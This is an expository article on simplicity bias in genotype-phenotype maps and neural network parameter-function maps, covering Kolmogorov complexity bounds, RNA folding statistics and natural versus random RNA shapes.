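# Bias toward simple outputs in genotype-phenotype maps and neural networks

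## Maps that send many inputs to few outputs

Many systems turn an input into an output by a fixed rule, and under many of these rules a random input nearly always gives one of a small set of outputs, which tend to be simple. RNA is the standard example. The sequence of chemical letters in a strand determines the shape it folds into, and most sequences fold into a small minority of the possible shapes. Similarly, an artificial neural network's numerical parameters determine which function it computes, and random parameters mostly give simple functions. Evolutionary biology and machine learning theory both study this bias, using much of the same mathematics. Both fields are interested in how it affects search, because evolution and training can favour an output that performs well only if that output turns up.

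### Genotypes and phenotypes

An organism's *genotype* is its genetic sequence. Its *phenotype* is the form or trait that the sequence produces, from the fold of one molecule to the plan of a body. (Nichol, Robertson-Tessi and colleagues (2019), in *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution*, credit Wilhelm Johannsen with first drawing the distinction explicitly.) A *mutation* is a change to the genotype, and the simplest kind, a point mutation, swaps one letter for another. *Fitness* measures how well an individual with a given phenotype survives and reproduces in a given environment. *Selection* is the process by which fitter phenotypes spread because they leave more descendants. *Drift* is the part of evolutionary change that comes from chance. In a standard model with a fixed population of $N$ individuals, a mutation with no effect on fitness has a $1/N$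 chance of spreading to everyone. A beneficial mutation has a better chance, but it can still die out by accident.

The *genotype-phenotype map* is the rule that assigns to each genotype the phenotype it produces. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026) points out that biologists can define such a map at any scale. Real organisms don't strictly follow such a rule, because the same genotype can produce different phenotypes in different environments or by chance. Most computational work ignores this and assigns each genotype exactly one phenotype. *From genotypes to organisms* (Manrubia, Cuesta and colleagues, 2020) notes that allowing several phenotypes per genotype quickly requires too much computation.

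Each genotype produces one phenotype, so genotypes can be grouped by the phenotype they produce. The group for a given phenotype is its *neutral set*, called "neutral" because a mutation from one member to another doesn't change the phenotype. The phenotype's *frequency* is the share of all possible genotypes in its neutral set, which is also the chance that a random genotype produces it. Frequency is a property of the map and doesn't depend on how many living creatures carry the phenotype, so a high-frequency phenotype may have no living carriers.

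A map has *phenotype bias* when frequencies differ greatly between phenotypes. A map can have many more genotypes than phenotypes without being biased. Greenbury and Ahnert (2015) report in *The organization of biological sequences into constrained and unconstrained parts* that RNA strands of twelve letters have about 17 million possible sequences and 57 shapes. An even split would give each shape roughly 294,000 sequences, but this map is biased because some shapes have far more sequences than others.

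### Weights and functions

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers, the *weights*, and passes on an output that depends on the sum. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the *loss*, a number that measures how far the network's outputs on the training examples are from the right answers. It usually does this by *gradient descent*, which repeatedly shifts the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest.

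The *parameter-function map* takes each setting of a network's weights to the input-output function the network computes with those weights. Valle Pérez (2018) defined it in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. A follow-up, *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019), examines the probability $P(f)$ that random weights give the function $f$.

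A single unit with two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1, illustrates the idea. It outputs 1 when $w_1x_1+w_2x_2>0$ and 0 otherwise, and its two weights are drawn independently from the same normal distribution centred on zero. A quarter of the time both weights are negative, and the output is always 0. Another quarter of the time both are positive, and the output is 1 whenever at least one input is 1. The remaining half is split evenly among four other functions, such as "copy $x_1$", so each occurs an eighth of the time. The other ten of the sixteen possible functions never occur. Because weights vary continuously, they can't be counted as genotypes can, so the counterpart of frequency is a *volume*, meaning the probability mass of the weights that compute a given function.

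A neural network's weights correspond to the genotype, the function it computes to the phenotype, and low loss, roughly, to high fitness. The correspondence is weakest in how genotypes and weights change. Mutations occur regardless of whether they help, whereas gradient descent uses the slope of the loss to choose a change that should reduce it, so a result about what random mutation finds doesn't automatically apply to training.

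### A ten-bit genome

In one example map, the genome has ten bits and the phenotype is the number of 1s before the first 0. Bits after that 0 have no effect. There are $2^{10}=1{,}024$ genomes and 11 phenotypes. In the table, an x marks a bit that can take either value, and the last column gives the share of the ten possible single-bit mutations that leave the phenotype unchanged.

| Leading 1s | Genomes | Size of neutral set | Frequency | Mutations survived |
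|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0xxxxxxxxx | 512 | 1/2 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 10xxxxxxxx | 256 | 1/4 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 110xxxxxxx | 128 | 1/8 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 1110xxxxxx | 64 | 1/16 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 11110xxxxx | 32 | 1/32 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 111110xxxx | 16 | 1/64 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 1111110xxx | 8 | 1/128 | 0.3 |
| 7 | 11111110xx | 4 | 1/256 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 111111110x | 2 | 1/512 | 0.1 |
| 9 | 1111111110 | 1 | 1/1,024 | 0 |
| 10 | 1111111111 | 1 | 1/1,024 | 0 |

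An even split would give each phenotype about 93 genomes. As it is, the top three phenotypes take 896 of the 1,024.

The halving comes from the number of bits that have to be right. Three leading 1s require the four bits 1110 and leave six bits free, which makes $2^6=64$ genomes. Four leading 1s require five bits and leave five free, which makes 32. In general a phenotype that needs $\ell$ particular bits has frequency

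$$f = 2^{-\ell}.$$

(The last two rows tie because both need all ten bits right.)

The last column of the table is *mutational robustness*. For a single genotype it is the fraction of point mutations that leave the phenotype unchanged, and for a phenotype it is the average of that fraction over the neutral set. In the ten-bit map a mutation to a free bit changes nothing and a mutation to any of the $\ell$ required bits always changes the phenotype, so the robustness is

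$$\rho = 1-\frac{\ell}{10} = 1+\frac{\log_2 f}{10}.$$

Frequent phenotypes survive more mutations, but robustness grows only with the logarithm of frequency. Each extra free bit doubles the neutral set, because its two values combine with every setting of the other free bits. But it makes only one more of the ten possible mutations harmless. So frequency varies by a factor of 512 down the table, while robustness rises only from 0 to 0.9.

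The phenotype with five leading 1s still has a robustness of 0.4, far more than its frequency alone would provide. *Maximum mutational robustness in genotype–phenotype maps follows a self-similar blancmange-like curve* (Mohanty, Greenbury and colleagues, 2023) compares real maps with a random one, which keeps the size of every neutral set but assigns genotypes to phenotypes at random. In the random map, a mutation lands back in the same set with a probability of about $f$, the phenotype's frequency. For the phenotype with five leading 1s, this would be 1/64, or 0.016. The actual robustness is higher because the members of a neutral set are neighbours. They differ only in their free bits, so single mutations can lead from any member to any other without changing the phenotype.

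Mohanty and colleagues also prove that, for genotypes of length $L$ over an alphabet of $k$ letters, no set of $n$ genotypes can have a robustness above $\log_k(n)/L$. Every phenotype in the ten-bit map reaches this maximum, which makes the map an extreme case. But in RNA folding and in a simplified model of protein folding, many connected pieces of neutral sets also reach the exact maximum for their size (small pieces more often than large ones). The logarithmic relation is widespread. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* (Martin, Camargo and Louis, 2024) lists reports of it from models of gene regulation and protein assembly, and from measurements of which sequences bind to proteins that control genes.

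### Constrained and unconstrained sites

Biologists call the ten-bit map's mechanism the model of constrained and unconstrained sites. A site (a position in the sequence) is constrained if changing it changes the phenotype, and unconstrained otherwise. Greenbury and Ahnert proposed that this division explains the properties that very different genotype-phenotype maps share, including phenotype bias. In RNA, mutations in the paired stretches of a fold (the stems) tend to alter its shape, while mutations in the loops between them often don't. In DNA, protein-coding stretches are far more sensitive to mutation than the stretches around them.

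The idea was tested on a map barely more complicated than the one above. Its genomes have $L=16$ bits. The coding sequence runs up to and including the first "11", which acts as a stop marker, and the bits after it don't affect the phenotype. Each distinct coding sequence is its own phenotype. The formulas are the same as before, with frequency $2^{-\ell}$ and robustness $1-\ell/L$ for a coding sequence of length $\ell$. But the number of phenotypes at each length now follows the Fibonacci numbers, with one of length two, one of length three, then two, three and five. Rare phenotypes are therefore numerous, and a ranking of neutral sets by size follows a power law, broadly like the rankings for RNA and for model protein complexes.

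Manrubia and Cuesta (2017), in *Distribution of genotype network sizes in sequence-to-structure genotype-phenotype maps*, extended the model towards real molecules. They start with $\ell$ constrained sites at the front of the sequence and $L-\ell$ free sites behind, which gives $k^{\ell}$ phenotypes with $k^{L-\ell}$ compatible genotypes each. For every value of $\ell$, these add up to all $k^L$ possible genotypes, so the same genotype is compatible with several phenotypes, and the genotypes then have to be divided among the phenotypes. In the ten-bit map, the first 0 in the genome does this by marking where the constrained part ends. The number of phenotypes of size $S$ then falls off as $S^{-2}$.

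This changes once the constrained sites can lie anywhere. The number of possible arrangements multiplies the number of phenotypes, most of all at intermediate sizes, and the power law gives way to a lognormal distribution, a bell curve in the logarithm of the size. Manrubia and Cuesta find that RNA belongs with this second case. Its sites are also not simply free or fixed. They use the *versatility* $v_i$ of a site, the average number of letters that can stand there without changing the phenotype, and the size of a neutral set is then approximately

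$$S \approx v_1 v_2 \cdots v_L.$$

In the ten-bit map, a required bit has versatility 1 and a free bit has versatility 2, so the product of the versatilities is exactly the number of inputs that give an output. Manrubia and colleagues report that the product is a very good approximation for RNA and for two models built around protein folding, although sites there need not act independently.

A free site can start to matter after a mutation elsewhere. The genomes 0000000000 and 0111111111 have the same phenotype, but flipping the first bit gives the first genome a phenotype with one leading 1 and the second a phenotype with ten. Each of the 512 genomes that begin with 0 is one mutation away from only one other phenotype, but together they are one mutation away from all ten others. Drift among the free bits therefore changes what the next mutation can produce, even though it leaves the current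 phenotype the same. In several maps, phenotypes that survive more mutations also tend to have more different phenotypes one mutation away. *Phenotypes can be robust and evolvable if mutations have non-local effects* connects this pattern to mutations that, like the flip of the first bit here, alter the constraints at other sites.

Martin and colleagues tested whether the division of sites into constrained and unconstrained fully explains phenotype bias. They used Richard Dawkins's biomorphs, branching stick figures that a computer draws from nine whole-number genes. The ninth gene sets how many stages of growth the figure goes through, and a figure that stops early leaves some of the other genes unused and therefore unconstrained. Across 46 million genotypes and nearly 10 million distinct figures, neutral sets differed in size by more than six orders of magnitude. When they held the ninth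 gene fixed, the constrained-site model predicted neutral sets of equal size, but the bias toward simple figures remained. A plain vertical line, for example, can arise from overlapping strokes of many different lengths, whereas a more elaborate figure needs its strokes in particular proportions.

Idle sites can't explain why simple figures are more common in that case. In the ten-bit map, frequent phenotypes have short descriptions by construction, since a phenotype of frequency $2^{-\ell}$ takes $\ell$ bits to specify. Nobody built this into RNA folding or neural networks, so we need a more general argument for why frequent outputs tend to be simple there too. That argument must also allow for simple outputs that are rare. For example, one of the two rarest phenotypes in the table has a very short description, "ten 1s in a row".

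It is also unclear how much of the bias remains when a search rewards performance. Manrubia and colleagues describe the traditional argument that little does, because a fitter phenotype outgrows its rivals exponentially and this outweighs differences in how often mutations produce each phenotype. In the ten-bit map, the answer depends on which phenotypes are fitter. Suppose every additional leading 1 raises fitness. Then from any phenotype short of the top, one mutation in ten (the one that flips the first 0) is an improvement, and a population can climb from the most common phenotype to the rarest in at most ten such steps. Now suppose instead that only two phenotypes are fitter than zero leading 1s, the one with a single leading 1 and the one with ten, and that the one with ten is much fitter. In a population spread evenly over the 512 genomes that begin with 0, a mutation produces the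 lesser improvement with probability 1/20 and the greater with probability 1/5,120. The lesser one appears 256 times as often and may well take over the population before the greater one first appears. For neural networks, the corresponding question is whether gradient descent ends up at the functions that occupy the most volume among the weights that fit the training data. Valle Pérez's guarantee of good generalisation assumes that training samples those weights close to uniformly, which has to be tested empirically.

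## Why random inputs favour simple outputs

### Typing programs instead of text

A monkey pressing digit keys at random has a $10^{-2400}$ chance of typing the first 2,400 digits of π. Suppose the monkey instead has a keyboard with 100 keys, and a computer runs whatever it types as a program. A 200-character program can print those digits, and the monkey has a $100^{-200}$, or $10^{-400}$, chance of typing it. That is still extremely unlikely, but $10^{2000}$ times more likely than typing the digits directly. Zenil (2020), in *A Review of Methods for Estimating Algorithmic Complexity*, uses π to make the same point, and Zenil and Soler–Toscano (2013), in *Infinite Monkey Theorem*, credit the general result to Ray Solomonoff and Leonid Levin. The advantage depends on the digits having a pattern. A program that prints 2,400 patternless digits has to contain them in some form, so the monkey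 is no more likely to type the program than the digits.

The *Kolmogorov complexity* $K(x)$ of a string $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces $x$ and then stops. The program runs on a *universal Turing machine*, an idealised computer that can carry out any algorithm. A string of a million 0s has very low complexity. A string of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because there are fewer than $2^k$ programs shorter than $k$ bits, far too few to produce most million-bit strings when $k$ is well below a million. Switching to a different universal machine changes $K(x)$ by at most a constant, written $O(1)$, that doesn't depend on $x$ (the *invariance theorem*).

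Suppose the machine reads random bits as its program, and no valid program is the beginning of another. A particular program of $l$ bits then comes up with probability $2^{-l}$. Let $P(x)$ be the probability that the machine outputs $x$. In 1974 Levin proved the *coding theorem*:

$$2^{-K(x)} \le P(x) \le 2^{-K(x)+O(1)}.$$

The left-hand inequality holds because the shortest program for $x$ alone contributes $2^{-K(x)}$. The right-hand inequality is harder to prove and means that all the longer programs for $x$ together raise the probability by no more than a constant factor. So, up to that factor, each extra bit of complexity halves an output's probability, much as each extra constrained site did in the ten-bit genome.

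The theorem doesn't apply directly to RNA or to neural networks. No general method can calculate $K(x)$, and the unknown constant may be large compared with the complexity of a short string. RNA folding also isn't a universal computer, because a folding program always finishes, whereas a universal machine runs some programs forever.

### A one-sided bound for ordinary maps

Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, adapted a standard argument to get a weaker bound for maps that always finish. Call the map $f$, let $n$ fix the size of its input space, and let $P(x)$ now be the frequency of output $x$. The argument goes as follows:

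1. Write a program that runs through every input, applies $f$, and lists each output with its frequency. If $f$ and $n$ are already available, this program has a fixed short length, however enormous the list.
2. Assign each output on the list a binary code word, with shorter code words for more frequent outputs. A standard recipe, the Shannon–Fano–Elias code, needs about $1-\log_2 P(x)$ bits for output $x$. An output that takes a quarter of the inputs gets 3 bits, and one that takes a millionth of them gets about 21.
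3. The program and the code word together are a complete description of $x$. The shortest description can't be longer than this one, so $K(x|f,n) \le -\log_2 P(x) + O(1)$, where $K(x|f,n)$ is the complexity of $x$ when $f$ and $n$ come for free.
4. Rearranging gives

$$P(x) \le 2^{-K(x|f,n)+O(1)}.$$

This argument doesn't depend on how $f$ works. A frequent output is simple because its short code word on the map's list serves as a short description of it. But a simple output may still be rare and have a long code word, because its short description can come from somewhere other than the list.

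The bound still measures complexity relative to the map, so a complex output can be frequent if the map itself contains it. For example, a map's rule could include a long patternless string and send half of all inputs to it. That string would be complex on its own but simple given the map. Dingle and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring the map to have a short description compared with its typical outputs. Then $K(x|f,n)$ is close to $K(x)$, and the formula can use $K(x)$, which doesn't depend on the map. RNA folding meets this requirement because the same physical rules apply to strands of any length.

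### The working formula

To get numbers out of this, Dingle and colleagues replace $K(x)$ with a *descriptional complexity* $\tilde K(x)$, a computable stand-in, and absorb the unknown constants into two numbers $a>0$ and $b$ that depend on the map but not on the output:

$$P(x) \lesssim 2^{-a\tilde K(x)-b}.$$

This last step is an approximation, and they don't claim to have proved it. They call the pattern it describes *simplicity bias*, meaning that the highest frequency an output can have falls exponentially as its complexity rises.

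They estimate the slope $a$ without measuring any frequencies. By their argument, the bound should fall to about $1/N_O$ at the most complex output, where $N_O$ is the number of different outputs. With $b=0$, this gives

$$a \approx \frac{\log_2 N_O}{\max \tilde K(x)}.$$

Zero is also their default guess for $b$, though a small sample of outputs usually gives a better value.

Their usual $\tilde K$ comes from a compression method that Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv published in 1976. The method cuts a string into "words", each the shortest stretch that hasn't already appeared. The complexity is the number of words times $\log_2$ of the string's length, averaged over reading the string forwards and backwards. For example, 0110100011101100 splits into 0, 1, 10, 100, 0111 and 01100. It has six words in each direction and $\log_2 16=4$, so it scores $6\times 4=24$. The alternating string 0101010101010101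 splits into only three words and scores 12. Dingle and colleagues treat constant strings separately, and sixteen 0s score 4.

The map must meet four conditions besides being simple. It needs many more inputs than outputs, so that some outputs can appear more often than others, and it needs a large number of outputs, because the pattern is less clear in small systems. It must be nonlinear, since by their argument a linear map can't favour any output. It also must not produce many outputs like the digits of π, which a short program can generate but in which a compression method detects no pattern.

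### RNA, body clocks, trading and plants

RNA strands of 55 letters have about $1.3\times10^{33}$ possible sequences and roughly $10^{13}$ shapes. Dingle and colleagues folded 20,000 random sequences by computer and used a sampling method to estimate the size of each shape's neutral set. They wrote each shape as a string of bits to measure its complexity. The slope formula gave $a=0.32$, and the sample gave $b=3.2$. An extra 30 units of complexity therefore lower the bound by a factor of $2^{0.32\times30}=2^{9.6}$, or about 780. The estimated frequencies stayed just below the bound. Setting $b=0$ instead raises the bound only about ninefold, and the prediction remained reasonable.

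They ran the same test on three different systems. The first is a model of the daily body clock, with nine equations and 15 adjustable parameters. They recorded its output, a concentration curve, as rising or falling at 50 successive times. The second is a standard model of prices that move randomly but are pulled back toward an average. They recorded whether the price was above or below a threshold at 40 times. The third is a set of rules for growing branching plant shapes (L-systems), and they enumerated every valid rule of up to nine symbols.

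| Map | $a$ | $b$ | Fall in the bound over 30 units | Share of outputs that take half the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNA shapes, 55 letters | 0.32 | 3.2 | 780-fold | under 0.1% |
| Body clock | 0.31 | 1.0 | 630-fold | 2% |
| Trading model | 0.60 | −4.38 | 260,000-fold | 0.6% |
| Plant growth | 0.13 | 2.41 | 15-fold | 3% |

(Thirty units is a bigger step in some maps than in others. By the slope formula, complexity reaches about 135 for the RNA shapes but only about 67 for the trading model.)

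All four maps show simplicity bias, and the predicted slopes fit well. In the body-clock model, most of the sampled outputs had probabilities within one or two orders of magnitude of the bound. For RNA, random sampling misses many shapes, because random sequences nearly always fold into frequent ones. Dingle and colleagues expect many more rare shapes to exist, including simple ones.

### Bias without simplicity

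A map can be strongly biased and still not favour simple outputs. Dingle and colleagues built such a map from a 32 × 32 table of numbers, each randomly set to 1 or −1. The map multiplies a 32-bit input by this table and turns each of the 32 results into a 0 if it is negative and a 1 otherwise. More than half of the inputs lead to fewer than 0.1% of the outputs, a bias similar to that in RNA. But an output's frequency has no correlation with its complexity. The table holds 1,024 independent random entries, so the map is far more complex than any of its 32-bit outputs, and which outputs it favours depends on the random values in the table.

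Dingle and colleagues then made the table simpler in stages. They chose only the first row and filled in the others by shifting it one place at a time. Across 25,000 such tables, simplicity bias appeared only when the first row was itself very simple. (Even then the slope formula did poorly for the table they examined most closely, possibly because a large share of inputs gave all 0s, and they had to fit the slope to the data.)

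Random weights need not destroy simplicity bias in neural networks, even though the multiply-and-threshold step resembles a network layer. In the parameter-function map, the weights are the input and the map is the architecture, which usually has a short description however many weights it contains.

Pseudorandom outputs would break the working formula in a different way. A random number generator is a short program whose outputs look incompressible. Their true complexity is low, so they can be frequent without violating the exact bound. But Lempel–Ziv would score them as complex, so frequent ones would appear far above the line. Dingle and colleagues exclude such maps by assumption and leave them for later study.

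### Simple outputs that are rare

The opposite deviation, a simple output far below the line, is very common. *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (Alaskandarani and Dingle, 2022) reports it in essentially every map where simplicity bias has been studied. For instance, the single unit with two weights often produces "always output 0" but never the equally simple "always output 1".

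On a universal machine this can't happen, because the shortest program for $x$ is always a possible input and guarantees $x$ a frequency of at least $2^{-K(x)}$. A more limited map may have no short way to make $x$. Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs*, give several examples:

- In dot-bracket notation, matching brackets mark paired letters and dots mark unpaired ones. The 15-letter RNA shapes `((.(.(...).).))` and `.((.((...)).)).` have the same descriptional complexity, but the second is about 560 times as frequent. The first contains pairs that stand alone, and these are hard to form.
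- A finite state transducer reads and writes one symbol at a time and has a fixed number of internal states. Fifteen 0s followed by fifteen 1s is a simple string, but making it requires counting to fifteen, which a transducer with only a few states does badly.
- A single-unit network with seven inputs rarely gives a 1 only for 1000000 and 0111111. It much more often gives a 1 only for 1000000 and 0100000, a function of similar complexity. An input with six 1s has a lot in common with many other inputs, so the network seldom treats it as an exception.

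The 2020 paper also limits how much such outputs can matter. Take $n$-bit inputs. To describe an input $p$, it is enough to name its output $x$ and then give the position of $p$ among the $2^nP(x)$ inputs that produce $x$. This takes about $K(x|f,n)+\log_2(2^nP(x))$ bits, which can't be less than the complexity of $p$. Rearranging gives a lower bound:

$$P(x)\ge 2^{-K(x|f,n)-[n-K(p|f,n)]+O(1)}.$$

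The bracket is the number of bits by which $p$ is simpler than a typical random input. So if an output's frequency is $\Delta$ bits below the upper bound (lower by a factor of $2^{\Delta}$), every input that produces it must be at least about $\Delta$ bits simpler than a random one. In the RNA example, the most complex sequence that folds into the rare shape scores 8.6, against 21.4 for the common shape. Only about one input in $2^{\Delta}$ is $\Delta$ bits simpler than random, so all the outputs at least $\Delta$ bits below the upper bound have a combined frequency of at most about $2^{-\Delta+1}$. For a thousandfold shortfall ($\Delta=10$), that is about 0.2%, up to the unknown constant. Dingle and colleagues checked this total in eight maps and found that it fell as $\Delta$ grew, roughly as predicted.

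Most inputs therefore give outputs whose frequency is near the upper bound, even when most outputs are far below it. Complexity predicts an output's frequency fairly well when the output comes from a random input, but may not when it is picked uniformly from the list of outputs.

Alaskandarani and Dingle measured how much predictive power is left by guessing that the simpler of two outputs was more frequent, which requires neither $a$ nor $b$. Random guessing would be right half the time. For pairs generated by random inputs, the guess was right 79% of the time for a finite state transducer, 78% for RNA, 82% for random polynomial curves and 81% for economic time series from the World Bank. For pairs picked with equal probability from the observed outputs, accuracy fell to 63%, 71%, 73% and 80%, in the same order. The 63% is the most trustworthy of these because only the transducer's outputs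 had been sampled thoroughly. The others are probably too high.

They also looked for what separates common simple outputs from rare ones. In the transducer, the time series and RNA, strings that often switch between 0 and 1 tend to be rarer than equally complex strings that rarely switch. They suggest, tentatively, that many natural systems do not change easily. They don't know why the rarest outputs at nearly every level of complexity have about the same frequency. *Exploring simplicity bias in 1D dynamical systems* (2024) treats an abundance of rare simple outputs as a sign of simplicity bias.

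Even if neural networks and nature both favour simple functions, they may not favour the same ones. Alaskandarani and Dingle raise this point about the claim that simplicity bias explains why neural networks generalise. The two sets of simple functions would have to overlap, and the bound alone can't establish that they do.

### One simple output against all the complex ones

Dingle and colleagues note in their 2018 paper that even when a simple output is much more frequent than any one complex output, a random input may still be more likely to give a complex output, because there are so many complex outputs.

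*Leveraged Learning* (2026) works through a case with all 65,536 functions that turn four bits into one. It gives each function a weight that shrinks by a factor of $e\approx2.7$ with each unit of complexity. Ten functions need no logic gates at all and have complexity 0, while 940 have complexity 3. Each of the ten simplest outweighs each of the 940 about twentyfold. As groups, however, the ten have 4% of the total weight and the 940 have 19%, the largest share of any level. (The weights here are an assumption and don't come from random inputs to a real map.)

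The balance between simple and complex outputs depends on how fast the number of outputs grows with complexity. *Beyond Typical Strings* (Erturk, Sharkey and colleagues, 2026) estimates that, for strings of 64 to 640 bits, the number with Lempel–Ziv complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$. If each string's frequency fell as $2^{-K}$, the total frequency at each level of complexity would be roughly the same. If frequency fell more slowly, complex outputs could together be more frequent than simple ones.

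Simplicity bias implies that random inputs give outputs that are simpler on average than the full list of outputs. Dingle and colleagues used this comparison to detect the bias in their shifted-row tables. The typical output can still be moderately complex when the bias is present.

### Unknown constants and the choice of measure

A sceptic could say that the working formula is too flexible. It leaves out an unknown constant, it has two adjustable numbers, and whoever tests it also chooses the complexity measure. A line can be drawn above any set of data points, so a fitted upper bound is weak evidence by itself.

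The constant matters most for short strings, where changing the universal machine can change which of two strings counts as simpler. According to *Algorithmic complexity for psychology* (2014), the invariance theorem gives no reason to expect probability and complexity to rank short strings in the same order. Using a compression method doesn't avoid the problem because, as *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy* (2016) points out, there is no rule for choosing the method. Zenil's more basic objection is that Lempel–Ziv methods detect only statistical repetition, which ordinary information theory already measures, and miss the other regularities that make Kolmogorov complexity useful.

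The pairwise guesses are a good answer to the worry about fitting, because they use no adjustable numbers and still beat chance in every map tested. The slope formula leaves less freedom than a fitted line, since it needs only the number of outputs and the maximum complexity. The random table shows that the test can fail, because it is as biased as RNA but has no trend when complexity is measured in the same way.

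The choice of complexity measure can matter. Erturk and colleagues compared five measures on 200-bit strings, sampling every level of complexity evenly so that complex strings didn't vastly outnumber the rare simple ones. The 1976 Lempel–Ziv measure and context tree weighting, which scores a string by how well a mixture of statistical models predicts each next bit, ranked strings very similarly despite their different designs. But Lempel and Ziv's 1978 method and the block decomposition method, which adds up complexities calculated in advance from small Turing machines, picked out different patterns from each other.

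Block decomposition, one of the alternatives Zenil's review discusses, is conceptually closer to Kolmogorov's definition. In this comparison, however, it scored many strings as complex that the 1976 measure scored as simple, and the reverse was less common. It is therefore hard to regard block decomposition as simply better at detecting patterns.

The trend also appears with a measure that doesn't compress strings. In *How symmetry and complexity shape three-dimensional programmable self-assembly*, Agrawal, Bohlin and Louis (2026) simulated cubes that stick together face to face according to randomly chosen rules. They measured a structure's complexity as the least information needed to specify rules that build it. The probability of a structure again fell roughly exponentially with its complexity. They argue that this happens because a structure with a short set of rules can also arise from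 many longer sets.

These results support the working formula as an empirical regularity, but the theorem behind it doesn't guarantee that the formula will hold for a new map. The 2020 paper by Dingle and colleagues leaves open when the constants are small enough to ignore and why rough approximations to Kolmogorov complexity work so well.

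## Natural RNA shapes and random sequences

The bias in RNA folding shows up in random sequences, but the RNA in living cells isn't random, because selection has acted on it for billions of years. If the genotype-phenotype map has a large influence on which shapes organisms use, natural shapes should resemble those of random sequences, whereas if fitness alone determined them, they could come from anywhere in the range of possible shapes. Researchers can compare the two because databases hold many thousands of natural sequences and computers can quickly predict how short strands fold.

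### Folding a strand by computer

An RNA strand is a chain of four kinds of letter, A, C, G and U. When the strand bends back on itself, A can pair with U, and G can pair with C or U. Here, an RNA's "shape" means its *secondary structure*, the pattern of these pairs. Secondary structure doesn't specify the letters' positions in space, but it largely determines them and is much easier to predict.

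In dot-bracket notation, `...((....))....` represents a strand with one stem of two base pairs enclosing a loop of four letters. According to *Insertions and deletions in the RNA sequence–structure map*, most research on the map from RNA sequence to structure uses ViennaRNA, a program that calculates the energy of a fold from known physical values and searches for the most stable fold, the one with the lowest free energy. In *The structure of the genotype-phenotype map strongly constrains the evolution*, Dingle, Schaper and Louis (2015) cite a test in which a related method correctly predicted about 73% of base pairs in known structures. They avoided programs that also learn from known structures, because these could build a preference for natural shapes into the map.

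### Sampling sequences and sampling shapes

Dingle, Schaper and Louis compare two ways of sampling RNA. Sampling shapes gives every possible shape an equal chance, while sampling sequences gives each shape a chance proportional to the number of sequences that fold into it. The difference is like that between picking a town at random from a list, which usually gives a small town, and picking a resident at random, who usually comes from a larger one. Because mutations change sequences, sampling sequences better indicates which shapes are available to selection.

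The roughly $10^{12}$ RNA sequences of length 20 produce 11,218 shapes with at least one base pair. The frequencies of these shapes span about ten orders of magnitude, and 5% of the shapes account for 58% of the sequences. *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace* (Dingle, Ghaddar and colleagues, 2021) estimates that the frequencies span over 50 orders of magnitude at length 100.

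The two methods also give different kinds of shape. At length 55, a random sequence folds into a shape with three or four stems on average, but the average over all possible shapes is about ten. Dingle, Schaper and Louis fitted a line to their sample in which each extra stem shrinks a shape's neutral set about 17-fold. By that fit, a typical ten-stem shape is about 300 million times rarer among random sequences than a typical three-stem one. Ten-stem shapes still dominate a list of all possible shapes because there are so many of them.

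Nobody can list every shape at these lengths, so the figures for sampling shapes are estimates. The 2015 paper extrapolates from the shapes that random sequences do reach, using a curve that fits the complete data for length 20. A separate calculation, which counts the ways a strand could pair up, gives nearly the same average number of stems.

### Natural sequences

*Non-coding RNA* works in the cell directly instead of carrying instructions for a protein. Examples are transfer RNA, which helps build proteins, and ribozymes, which speed up chemical reactions. Dingle, Schaper and Louis folded natural non-coding sequences of 20 to 126 letters from the fRNAdb database and estimated the size of each shape's neutral set. At length 126, these sizes averaged about $10^{51.9}$ for natural RNA and $10^{51.5}$ for random sequences (averaging the exponents). The average over all possible shapes was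 $10^{38.6}$. Natural RNA was also close to random sequences in its number of stems and mutational robustness.

This comparison covers the overall distribution but not individual shapes, because long natural strands rarely share the same shape. At length 30, shapes repeat often enough to count. In *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022) found 17,603 of about 3 million possible shapes among 40,554 natural sequences. A shape's frequency in the database correlated with its frequency among random sequences at 0.71, where 1 would be a perfect match. In both sets, frequent shapes tended to have low descriptional complexity, as the upper bound on frequency predicts.

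The small share of shapes found in nature is weak evidence on its own, because a database of 40,554 sequences can't contain more than 1.4% of 3 million shapes, whatever the cause. The correlation is better evidence because it concerns which shapes occur and how often, but it is noisy, since there are only 2.3 natural sequences per observed shape on average.

### Five levels of detail

Adding one base pair to a stem changes the dot-bracket shape but may not change what the molecule does. Related molecules with the same function often differ in such details. The RNAshapes method therefore groups shapes at five levels of *coarse-graining*. All five omit the lengths of stems and loops, and the higher levels omit more of the remaining detail.

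| Level | Shows breaks within a stem | Shows unpaired stretches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | all |
| 2 | yes | only outside all stems and where stems branch |
| 3 | yes | none |
| 4 | no | only outside all stems and where stems branch |
| 5 | no | none |

For instance, the rare shape compared earlier, `((.(.(...).).))`, becomes `[[[]]]` at level 3, and the common one, `.((.((...)).)).`, becomes `[[]]`. At level 5, both become `[]`, a single stem.

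Dingle, Ghaddar and colleagues used these levels to count shapes directly in RNAcentral, a larger database. They removed duplicate sequences, folded the rest and compared them with 5 million random sequences at each of the two shortest lengths and 1 million at each of the others. The correlations in the table are between the logarithms of the natural and random frequencies.

| Length | Level | Natural sequences | Natural shapes | Possible shapes (estimate) | Natural shapes also in the random sample | Correlation |
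|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3 | 3,160 | 18 | $10^4$ | 18 | 0.92 |
| 55 | 3 | 8,619 | 63 | $10^7$ | 63 | 0.93 |
| 70 | 5 | 78,075 | 16 | $10^6$ | 16 | 0.94 |
| 85 | 5 | 76,143 | 25 | $10^8$ | 24 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 5 | 20,314 | 35 | $10^9$ | 35 | 0.95 |
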